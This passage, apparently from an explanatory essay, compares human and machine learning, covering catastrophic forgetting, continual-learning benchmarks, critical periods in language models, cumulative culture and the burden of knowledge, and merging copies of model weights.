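The size of the network may matter more. The 16 gigabytes of memory in a Tesla's computer can hold at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. That is about 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain, though driving doesn't use the whole brain, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, part of the error depends only on the network's size, and that part is large for a network this small. More miles of data can partly make up for this by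 reducing the rest of the error, but they can't reduce the part due to size. On this view, the companies collect so much data partly because their cars can't run a bigger network.

Byrnes doesn't think size explains the gap. He argues that if any known algorithm could build on general experience as the teenager does, someone would already have used it for driving, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. He rejects the explanations that such a network would just be too big for a car or too expensive to train.

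Distillation lends his point some support, because a company could let a huge network learn from little driving and then train a smaller one to imitate it, keeping at least part of the gain. But nobody has published a test with a network anywhere near the size of the brain. One person who disagrees with Byrnes guessed there was about a 60% chance that an enlarged EfficientZero V2, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Even if that guess is right, the program would need far more driving time than the teenager.

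## Keeping old knowledge while learning new things

A teenager who learns to drive can still ride a bicycle, but a neural network that learned the two skills one after the other might well lose the first. People forget too, but usually more gradually. They also keep learning all their lives, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed once its developer has released it.

### How people forget

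In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published an experiment on himself. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to learn the same lists again. The saving was 58% after 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. He forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. People remember material longer if it is meaningful or if they review it at intervals.

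Forgetting depends on more than the passage of time. In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach tested two students who had learned syllables and then spent up to eight hours either asleep or awake. The students remembered far more after sleeping, perhaps because they took in nothing new that could interfere. The brain also seems to rehearse recent experiences during sleep. After a rat explores a place, cells in its hippocampus that fired together there tend to fire together again while it sleeps.

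The standard explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records each experience at once, using largely separate groups of cells for separate experiences. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, makes small changes to connections that many memories share, and so picks up what experiences have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus gradually replays recent experiences to the cortex, mixed with older ones. A child who sees an ostrich can therefore remember it that evening without starting to think that robins can't fly.

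The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but he remembered much of his childhood, as the theory would predict if those memories had already reached the cortex. He also got better at tracing shapes in a mirror, so some skills don't need the hippocampus. Later work complicated the theory slightly by showing that the cortex can learn quickly when a new fact fits existing knowledge.

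Learning also becomes less flexible with age, apart from the special sensitivity of early childhood. Mental speed starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing into middle age or beyond. A 60-year-old usually takes longer than a 20-year-old to learn unfamiliar software but knows more words.

### Why a network overwrites what it knew

A tiny network might score red berries, where +1 means edible and −1 means poisonous, by adding up the weights that apply to each berry. It has one weight each for "red", "strawberry" and "holly", all starting at zero. Training on strawberries raises "red" and "strawberry" equally until each reaches 0.5, for a total of 1. Training then moves on to holly berries, which start with a score of 0.5 because they are also red. To bring that score down to −1, the training program lowers "red" and "holly" by 0.75 each.

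| Stage | "Red" | "Strawberry" | "Holly" | Score for strawberries | Score for holly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After strawberries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After holly | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Both trained together | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The network has received no new information about strawberries, yet their score has dropped from 1 to 0.25. If it then trained on yew berries, which are also red and poisonous, the score would fall to −0.125 and strawberries would count as poisonous. The training program calculates only the error on the current examples, so nothing preserves the old score.

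The model has enough capacity for both berries, since the solution in the last row works for both. When every training step includes both berries, their opposing effects on the shared weight cancel out. The other two weights then come to encode the difference between the berries.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They taught a network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first skill as it gained the second. They also gave a network a memory test that psychologists had already tried on people, which involves learning a list of paired items and then a second list in which the same items have new partners. Learning the second list interfered with people's memory of the first too, but they could still recall about half of it, whereas the network could recall almost none.

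Pretraining mostly avoids forgetting by mixing all kinds of text together. Forgetting returns when developers fine-tune a model on something new. A common remedy is to mix in some of the old data, much as the hippocampus is thought to replay old memories to the cortex. This takes extra computation and requires access to the old data.

Brains may have other protections. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) describes a computer model in which different branches of the same nerve cell compute separately. In the model, inhibiting particular branches let overlapping groups of cells store new memories without erasing old ones. Nobody has yet confirmed this mechanism in a living brain.

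### Networks that stop being able to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. They tested it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks didn't lower its score. Its accuracy still fell from almost 90% on early tasks to below 80% by the 2,000th, no better than a simple linear classifier.

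Inside the network, many units no longer responded to anything, some weights had grown very large, and many of the remaining units duplicated each other. The researchers kept the network learning with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets the few units that contribute least to small random weights. The same year, Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood published a related method that also addresses forgetting, by making smaller changes to the units that matter most.

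The decline looks like ageing, but training causes it, not the passing of time. Dohare's networks were also tiny compared with leading language models, which developers fine-tune a limited number of times rather than thousands. If a network does become rigid, its owner can restore an earlier copy.

### Learning from the context and learning in the weights

A deployed model can learn quickly from context, but this learning is temporary and doesn't carry over into its weights, which learn slowly and stop changing at release. The weights stay fixed partly because of computing costs, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification. Test results, safety reviews and outside approvals refer to one exact file, so a changed file would need new ones. The paper proposes a way to update a model without altering the released file.

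In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) studied how the two kinds of learning interact. They had networks sort items, such as lines of different length and tilt, into categories A and B, a task modelled on an experiment with people. In the easy version, one feature decided the category, so short lines might belong to A and long ones to B. In the hard version, the category depended on both features together. The examples came either shuffled or in blocks, with all of one category before the other.

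A network that could learn only through its weights did better with shuffled examples in both versions of the task. When the examples came in blocks, its accuracy on A fell while it trained on B. The researchers then trained a network on many similar tasks until it could learn new ones from context. With the easy rule and blocked examples, this network was almost perfect straight away, and it made so few errors that its weights hardly changed. With the hard rule, in-context learning worked poorly, so errors changed the weights and the network forgot again.

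People also learn simple rules better from blocks of examples and complicated categories better from shuffled ones. They show a similar trade-off in memory. Someone who can hold the answers in working memory, the small store for current thoughts, learns fast but remembers less later. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, which a task that goes smoothly doesn't engage in the same way.

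The parallel is convincing but limited, because the network preferred blocked examples only after the researchers had trained it on blocked tasks. The experiment shows that one network can reproduce both human patterns, but not that the brain produces them in the same way. A released chatbot also lacks half of the mechanism, since its errors don't change its weights.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning also generalise differently. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on sentences that began with the name, then tested whether it could supply the name from the description. Its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose names that had appeared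 as answers in its training. When the researchers instead put all the facts into the context, the model answered nearly all of these questions correctly.

The gap was smaller in some tests, including comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning alone also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of 110 categories of animals and objects, probably because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, the context helped very little.

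The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model read the training material in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning, and in many cases better. McClelland, who co-wrote the 1995 theory, also worked on this study, and the method resembles his account of the brain, in which a fast-learning system supplies training material for a slow one. But the hippocampus is thought to replay experiences every night, whereas the researchers had to set up the transfer themselves.

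### Contexts, notes and updates in 2026

Researchers have developed more tests of how AI systems learn during use. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several, including one in which AI agents forecast world events from news they receive in chronological order.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested systems on six kinds of work, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers measured how much a system benefited from its earlier experience:

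gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system would score 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and scores 55 with experience, its gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The highest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history left in its context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. ACE, a dedicated memory system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. Agents often kept their early mistaken beliefs about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

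Those systems did not change the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, including several that do, on one model with 8 billion parameters. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved the finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. So new learning can overwrite old learning in plain text too, even when the weights don't change.

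Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the weights on new material while pulling the model's answers towards those of its previous version. A second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Methods based on distillation, including self-distillation, had trouble replacing the outdated facts, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". In self-distillation, the pull towards earlier answers probably explains this failure. Reinforcement learning handled the updates best, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

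The study also tested a method that adjusts the weights while the model processes each input and resets them before the next one. Results stayed flat or got worse from stage to stage, which isn't surprising because the method discards its updates.

The notes that models write for themselves have improved quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, has models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, ten times in a row and scores only the last two attempts. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The software condenses the model's context whenever it gets too long, so the model has to write down details to keep them. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the leading models of July showed no improvement even over 30 playthroughs. They repeated the same tactical mistakes and tried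 few different decks. An outside audit that month found their notes contained contradictions and filled up with irrelevant anecdotes.

Epoch AI separates learning from general skill by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Epoch AI has human scores from only 13 people and has to calculate their gains differently, by comparing their first two attempts with their last two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early attempts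 didn't count.

Better note-taking seems to be part of the reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the model chose which notes to carry forward and made up a compact shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found a similar trend. On 18 tasks where successive models began at similar levels, those released up to May 2026 improved considerably more in two hours than those from September 2025. The weights stayed fixed in the board game, so there at least the models have become better at learning despite the limit, which is still there.

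### Whether forgetting needs a cure

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the *Nature* study, wants to remove the limit. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the company hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The two also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating.

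The argument for continual updating is strong, but the proposed solution is still unproven. Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, which is different from preserving what it has learned. Measuring how useful each unit is could help with both, as it does in Elsayed and Mahmood's method, but nobody has shown this in a network the size of a leading language model.

The opposing view is that longer contexts will make a cure for forgetting unnecessary. If a model could keep everything it had read and done at work in its context, it would not need to store any of it in its weights. Two results above support this view. The full history beat every memory system in Asawa and colleagues' tests, and Lampinen and colleagues' model usually drew better inferences from its context than from fine-tuning.

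In the board game, Epoch AI condenses most models' contexts when they reach 250,000 tokens. This happens several times per playthrough, so each playthrough takes roughly half a million tokens or more. Ten would need at least five million, while the largest contexts in these tests hold about one million. Using more context doesn't always help. When Epoch AI raised the threshold to nearly the full context, Claude Fable 5 scored about 12 percentage points higher, but GPT-5.5 scored 13 points lower. Lampinen and colleagues also noticed that facts interfered with each other as the context grew. A long context with good notes may well be enough for work that lasts days, but a job that lasts years still seems to require moving some knowledge into the weights, unless contexts become much longer and models become much better at using them.

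Interference is the human limit that machines share most clearly, because brains and networks both store many memories in the same connections. A network's memories don't fade with time, since its saved weights don't change. Networks don't age either, though too much training can leave them similarly inflexible. Unlike healthy people, a chatbot without notes loses what it learns each day. It is more like Molaison, who kept his old knowledge and could follow a conversation but remembered nothing of it the next day. He had lost part of his brain, whereas a chatbot forgets partly because its developers don't yet have a reliable way to update it, and partly because they would have to test it again after each update.

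## Whether limited memory and slow maturation help learning

Some psychologists think that a child's small memory and slow development help her learn better, even though forgetting and a fixed brain size seem like disadvantages. If they are right, machines without those limits may lack something that helps children learn. Such a limit might arise in a machine without being designed, or its builders might have to add it deliberately. If they add it, it may or may not help the machine learn.

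The idea comes from a puzzle about language. People who start a language in childhood usually end up with better grammar than people who start as adults, even though adults remember more and reason better. The psychologist Elissa Newport reported in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990) that the level people finally reach declines steadily with starting age, then flattens out in adulthood. Some of the best evidence comes from deaf people who began learning a sign language as their first language at different ages, so interference from an earlier language can't explain the decline.

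Language learning may get worse with age because children have a special capacity for language that fades. Newport gave more attention to the idea, which she called "less is more", that it gets worse because other mental abilities grow. Suppose a learner hears a word made of three parts while watching an event with three features, such as who acted, how and when. If any one or more of the parts could express any one or more of the features, there are 7 × 7 = 49 possible pairings. A child who can hold only one part and one feature in mind at a time has at most nine to consider, and those are the ones that reveal the grammar.

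Adults also differ from children in motivation and in how much of the new language they hear, so researchers can't tell from human data alone whether limited memory helps learning. They therefore turned to neural networks, whose memory they can control.

### Networks that had to start small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language of about two dozen words. The network processed one word at a time and fed its internal state back into itself, which gave it a memory of the sentence so far. To predict "see" and not "sees" in "boys who chase dogs see girls", it had to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processed "who chase dogs".

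When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed to learn it, sometimes making errors even on a verb right next to its noun. The network succeeded when he divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences, and each later phase replaced 2,500 of them with complex ones, until the fifth had only complex ones.

Parents don't hide complex sentences from their children, so Elman also tried changing the learner. He gave the network the full language throughout but erased its memory after every three or four words. In each later phase he let it remember slightly more, and in the last phase he stopped erasing it. The first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final result was just as good.

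Elman's explanation was that a network with a short memory can learn only from short sentences and fragments. Those are enough to teach it to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. This early knowledge then steers it away from the many wrong solutions that fit complex sentences fairly well. He suggested that a long childhood, despite its dangers, may have survived in evolution partly because it helps learning in this way.

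He also showed that starting small can hinder learning. For example, a network might be trained to output yes when exactly one of two switches is on. If its trainer withholds the case where both are on until late in training, the network learns to output yes when at least one is on, and it typically can't correct this afterwards.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried and failed to reproduce the benefit of training on simple sentences first. They used a similar network and six versions of a similar language, most of which had added rules of meaning, such as that only dogs bark. Of their 240 networks, half started with simple sentences, and half trained throughout on a mixture in which 75% of the sentences were complex. Starting with simple sentences did not produce better results in any version, and on average it produced worse ones. Its disadvantage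 grew when the rules of meaning also linked the clauses of a sentence, as they do in English. They found a benefit only in an extreme case where every sentence was complex and the extra clauses were unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

The training settings may explain the disagreement. When Rohde and Plaut used settings close to Elman's, starting with the full language still worked better, but their networks' error was about 20 times as high as with their own settings. Elman's network may have failed at first because its settings were poor, although he reported the same failure with several other settings. Rohde and Plaut's 1997 paper mentions limited memory only briefly, reporting no benefit in preliminary runs. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) reports further simulations whose results conflicted with Elman's.

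Their explanation is that these networks learn relations between nearby words before relations between distant ones anyway, so a trainer gains nothing by imposing a progression from simple to complex. Researchers also dispute whether children start small. Arnon (2021), in *The Starting Big approach to language learning*, argues that phrases of several words are among children's basic building blocks of language, and that learning proceeds from the coarse to the fine.

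### Whether models have a critical period

A critical period is a stretch of early life after which learning becomes much harder. In language, people who start a second language late reach a lower level, and people who have used their first language beyond childhood keep it even when they stop hearing it. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, whereas Koreans adopted by French families as children could no longer recognise Korean. Some researchers attribute both effects to the maturing brain. Others think learning itself causes them, because any learner would become set in its first language.

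Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested the second view in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024). They trained two kinds of model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through each. Some models received both languages from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others received all their German or Finnish before any English. If experience alone closed the critical period, the models that received English later should have done worse in it, but they did as well or slightly better. When the researchers extended the training to 48 passes per language, the two groups performed about equally well.

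The models didn't retain their first language either. Those trained on English first lost almost all of it once training switched to the other language, unless the training still included English.

So a critical period did not appear unasked, and the researchers had to build one in. They used elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting that makes it costly to change the weights on which the first language depends:

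total error = error on the second language + λ × sum of (importance of each weight × its change²)

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the weights resist change. The researchers chose a value at which the models ended up equally good at both languages. At that value, the models kept much of their first language but learned English, their second, clearly worse. At high values, they kept the first language intact and learned almost nothing of the second. A built-in critical period thus protects old knowledge but doesn't help the models learn new things.

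These results refute the claim that every successful learner must develop a critical period. They are weaker evidence that biology causes the critical period in humans, since brains differ from these networks in many other ways. Earlier, much smaller networks did become harder to change as they learned, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their lower capacity may be the reason. Networks can also lose the ability to learn after thousands of tasks, but the models that produced these results switched languages only once.

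Experiments with speech models had similar results. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained HuBERT speech models on recordings of adults talking to small children in English and either Japanese or French. They switched languages at ten different points, then gave every model the same amount of training in the second language. They tested, for example, whether a model represented one speaker's "dig" as more like another speaker's "dig" than like "dog". Models that started English later did as well as early starters or better. When English came first, longer training in it led to more forgetting of English after the switch, the reverse of the human pattern. The late starters had also received more training in total, which may account for their advantage, but there was still no sign of a critical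 period.

Even adding a critical period on purpose takes some care. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) applied the same method to a model with only 7 million parameters, trained on 3,000 sentences per language. They set λ to 20, the value Constantinescu and colleagues had used for GPT-2. The penalty reduced the changes to important weights by about 6% and made almost no difference to how the model's main layers represented English sentences. The researchers ran each condition once and never varied when the second language began, so their experiment provides little evidence about critical periods.

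### Memory that grows during training

Elman's idea of a growing memory has done better in recent tests than his simple sentences. In Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, the learner was a small GPT-2 model that received 5 million words of speech to children. A model of this type scores each earlier token to decide how much it should influence the next prediction. The researchers subtracted a penalty from that score:

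penalty = slope × distance in tokens

The slope started at 1 and fell by 40% after each pass, reaching about 0.01 by the tenth. Each point of penalty divides a token's influence by about 2.7, so at first the penalty cut the influence of a token ten places back by a factor of about 22,000. By the end, it cut that influence by only about a tenth. The researchers compared this schedule with several others on a test of 13 kinds of grammar, on which guessing scores 50%, and repeated the experiment with text from Wikipedia.

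| Memory during training | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Grows at a steady rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Grows fast, then slowly, as in children | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinks | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The growing memory helped, but the fixed limit barely did. The model whose memory shrank was an imperfect check that the direction of change mattered, because it finished with the shortest memory and was presumably tested with it. That could have lowered its score regardless of what it had learned.

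Most of the gain came from a few kinds of grammar. Accuracy rose from 54% to 85% on words such as "any" and "ever", which fit only in certain sentences. Every model did no better than guessing on subject-verb agreement. Accuracy fell from 73% to 43% on sentences that leave a word out, such as "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more". Mita and colleagues suggest that learning such sentences requires a long memory from the beginning.

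The experiment supports the idea that a growing memory can help when someone builds it in, at least in a tiny model that would otherwise do little better than guess. Despite the paper's title, it didn't test whether learning becomes harder after a certain point.

A memory limit that stays fixed throughout training can also help if it spares the most recent words. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained language models on 10 million words with a memory of earlier words that faded with distance. They compared each model with one that had perfect memory, started from the same weights and saw the text in the same order. When even the most recent words faded, the models predicted text worse than those with perfect memory, and faster fading did more harm. When the models kept the last three to seven words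 perfectly and only older words faded, they did better than those with perfect memory at both prediction and grammar.

Oddly, the models with this more human memory were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Forgetting may have had other benefits, but it didn't make the models process sentences more as people do.

### Simple text first

BabyLM entrants have often tried curriculum learning, which means giving a model easy text before hard text. They have sorted text by sentence length, complexity, variety of vocabulary and the difficulty of the source, according to *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025). Thamma and Heilbron report that this work has shown no consistent benefit, which agrees with Rohde and Plaut's results.

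A more recent result is slightly positive. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a leading entry that trained on sequences of at most 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and finally on full-length text. It averaged 60.99 on tests of language understanding, against 59.70 for a comparable model without the schedule. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why starting small might work: the input is simpler, and a limited memory forces the learner to break it into manageable pieces. Short sequences could help for either reason, so the Chinese result doesn't show which one produced the gain.

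### Intelligence without human limits

Newport and Elman argued that a limit improves learning, whereas Griffiths argues that limits determine which abilities a mind needs. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing them all. People need good priors because they can't get more data, but AI developers often can, so they have less reason to look for better priors.

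He explains the long human childhood in a similar way. Suppose that trying a new route to work takes ten extra minutes and has a one in ten chance of saving two minutes on every later trip. The average saving is 0.2 minutes a trip, so the experiment is worthwhile only for someone who will make more than 50 trips. Exploring therefore benefits the young most, because they have the most time left to use what they find. By this reasoning, a machine that can pass its discoveries to thousands of copies would have no particular age at which to stop exploring.

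Limited computation also forces people to decide how much to think. Griffiths defines the value of a line of thought as the expected benefit of the action it leads to, minus the effort of thinking. Mental shortcuts save effort but sometimes lead to mistakes. This may be why psychologists, who study the mistakes, see people as irrational, while computer scientists are impressed by how many problems one brain can handle. Setting subgoals, such as finishing one side of a Rubik's cube, is one such shortcut. AI programs that play Go can do without subgoals, and experts have found some of the programs' moves alien because they could not identify the goal behind those moves.

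Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits may have intelligence of a different "flavor". Language models complicate the argument because they learned from text written by people with these limits. They often solve problems in steps, as people do, but they may have learned this from the text without needing it for the same reason people do. Griffiths also offers an explanation of human abilities, not an experimental test, and nobody has raised a mind without the limits for comparison.

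Griffiths's argument predicts that machines should resemble people wherever they face the same constraints. His example is a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth. It can't wait for instructions, collect millions of examples or use a data centre, so it would have to learn quickly from what it finds and choose carefully what to compute.

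## Passing knowledge on: schooling and culture against copying and sharing

One of the human limits Griffiths lists is that nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. A longer life or a bigger brain wouldn't remove this limit. When a surgeon retires, most of her skill goes with her, and her successor has to start at medical school. People partly get around this through culture. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) treats a society as a "collective brain", in which new ideas come from many people copying, combining and slightly improving what others already know.

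### How knowledge builds up between people

Much of what people pass on works even if nobody understands why. A cook who grates, soaks and dries bitter cassava doesn't need to know which step removes the cyanide. If she skips a step that looks pointless, the harm may take years to show, so it's safer to copy the whole recipe. One person, however able, reinvents very little, because they would have to find every step themselves, often with no sign of which ones matter. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues add that big innovations come mostly from luck or from recombining existing ideas, and rarely from reasoning about causes. Someone working alone has few ideas to recombine.

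Researchers use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and skills that improve over generations until no individual could have invented them. It requires accurate copying, because losses compound. If each generation passes on 95% of a craft, about 60% is left after ten generations. If each passes on 99%, about 90% is left. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes simulations of how such learning might have evolved. In simulated populations that already learned from each other, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. In populations that began mostly with lone learners, copying had to be almost perfect for this to happen.

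The number of learners may matter too. In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, everyone copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better. Suppose the best basket-maker scores 100 and her pupils' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of five pupils will then score about 97 on average, the best of ten about 100 and the best of a hundred about 110. A village with five pupils gradually loses the skill, even if its environment stays the same.

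Henrich and his co-workers tested a related prediction in the laboratory (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2021, *Sociality influences cultural complexity*). Beginners learned an image-editing program from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, the learners with five teachers got steadily better, while those with one teacher did not improve. In a second experiment, which started with people trained to tie difficult knots, learners with one teacher lost the skill faster than those with five.

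The evidence on group size is mixed. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which 366 men, in groups of 2 to 16, drew arrowheads and fishing nets over 15 rounds, and the larger groups did better. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), people built paper planes, and the smaller populations improved most. Henrich used his model to explain why Tasmania's people, cut off from the Australian mainland, came to have a simpler set of tools. Vaesen (2016) objects that such models link population to culture only under implausible conditions and conflict with the archaeological record. Having several teachers seems to help with difficult skills, but a large population doesn't guarantee progress.

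Larger groups allow people to specialise. If a person can hold a fixed amount of knowledge and divides it equally among ten fields, she reaches a tenth of the possible depth in each. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues give the example of a small town's only doctor, who has to know a little about everything, while a doctor in New York can concentrate on one part of the kidney. But specialists understand each other less well.

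### The burden of knowledge

The more a society knows, the longer newcomers take to learn enough to add something. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), he looked for signs of it in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors in public records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which people first patented something rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became more specialised, with the chance that their next patent was in a different field falling by about 6% per decade.

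Inventors first patented at about age 29 in almost every field, from nuclear technology to furniture. Jones argues that newcomers avoid fields that demand many more years of study unless the rewards are higher, so people study for about as long in every field. In fields with more to learn, they master a narrower part and work in bigger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, for example, worked out the microprocessor's architecture but needed Federico Faggin, who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

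Other evidence shows the same trends. Jones (2005) found in *Age and Great Invention* that leading innovators were eight years older when they began producing major ideas at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. Even *against the burden of knowledge*, a post that disputes the theory, lists findings that journal authors are getting older, that Nobel laureates do their best work later, and that fewer researchers contribute to several fields. The cause is less certain, since cheaper communication could also have made teams larger. But Jones found that, even within the same period, teams were larger for patents that built on a larger number of earlier patents, which cheaper communication would not explain.

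### Copying and pooling in machines

A trained network can pass on what it knows without any schooling. Take a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, and a person talking for as long as the transfer takes:

1 trillion parameters × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

39 bits per second × 160 seconds ≈ 6,200 bits

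According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the languages behind the figure for speech differ in syllables per second and in information per syllable, but the two multiply to nearly the same rate. At that rate, reading the model's whole file aloud would take about 13,000 years. That overstates the difference, because much of the file isn't knowledge. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the model would hold 2 trillion bits of facts, which would still take about 1,600 years to say.

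Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the standard method for training neural networks, thinks this difference gives machines a decisive advantage. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes brains as "mortal" computers, because what they learn depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and dies with it. A younger brain can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which is slow. Digital models can run on any suitable machine, and thousands of identical copies can train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. In a 2025 lecture, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said this makes machines "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

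For example, a certain weight might be 0.50 in two copies of a model. One copy reads French novels, and correcting its errors would raise the weight by 0.04. The other reads chemistry, and correcting its errors would lower the weight by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight. This makes them identical again after each step, so both benefit from what either has read.

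Companies already train large models by splitting each batch of text among copies on many chips and pooling what the copies learn. We could call that many minds sharing knowledge or one learner reading very fast. But copies of a released chatbot don't share what they pick up in conversations unless a developer collects it and trains on it.

### Where copying stops working

Pooling depends on the copies being identical at each step. A file of weights is no use to a network with a different number of layers or units, and even two networks of the same design usually can't be averaged if they were trained separately. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Even a layer of ten units has 3.6 million possible orders. In one network, the first unit might respond to stripes and the second to spots,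 while in another the order might be reversed. Both networks work, but averaging them produces two units that respond equally to both patterns, so the later layers can't tell a zebra from a leopard.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly avoid this, because their units keep the roles they started with. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse the average of two such models can be than the models themselves:

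extra error ≤ curvature × (distance between their weights)² ÷ 8

Curvature here means how quickly the slope of the error can change as the weights change. If two models move twice as far apart, averaging them can add up to four times as much error. Merging therefore suits copies that have specialised only a little and becomes riskier as their weights diverge.

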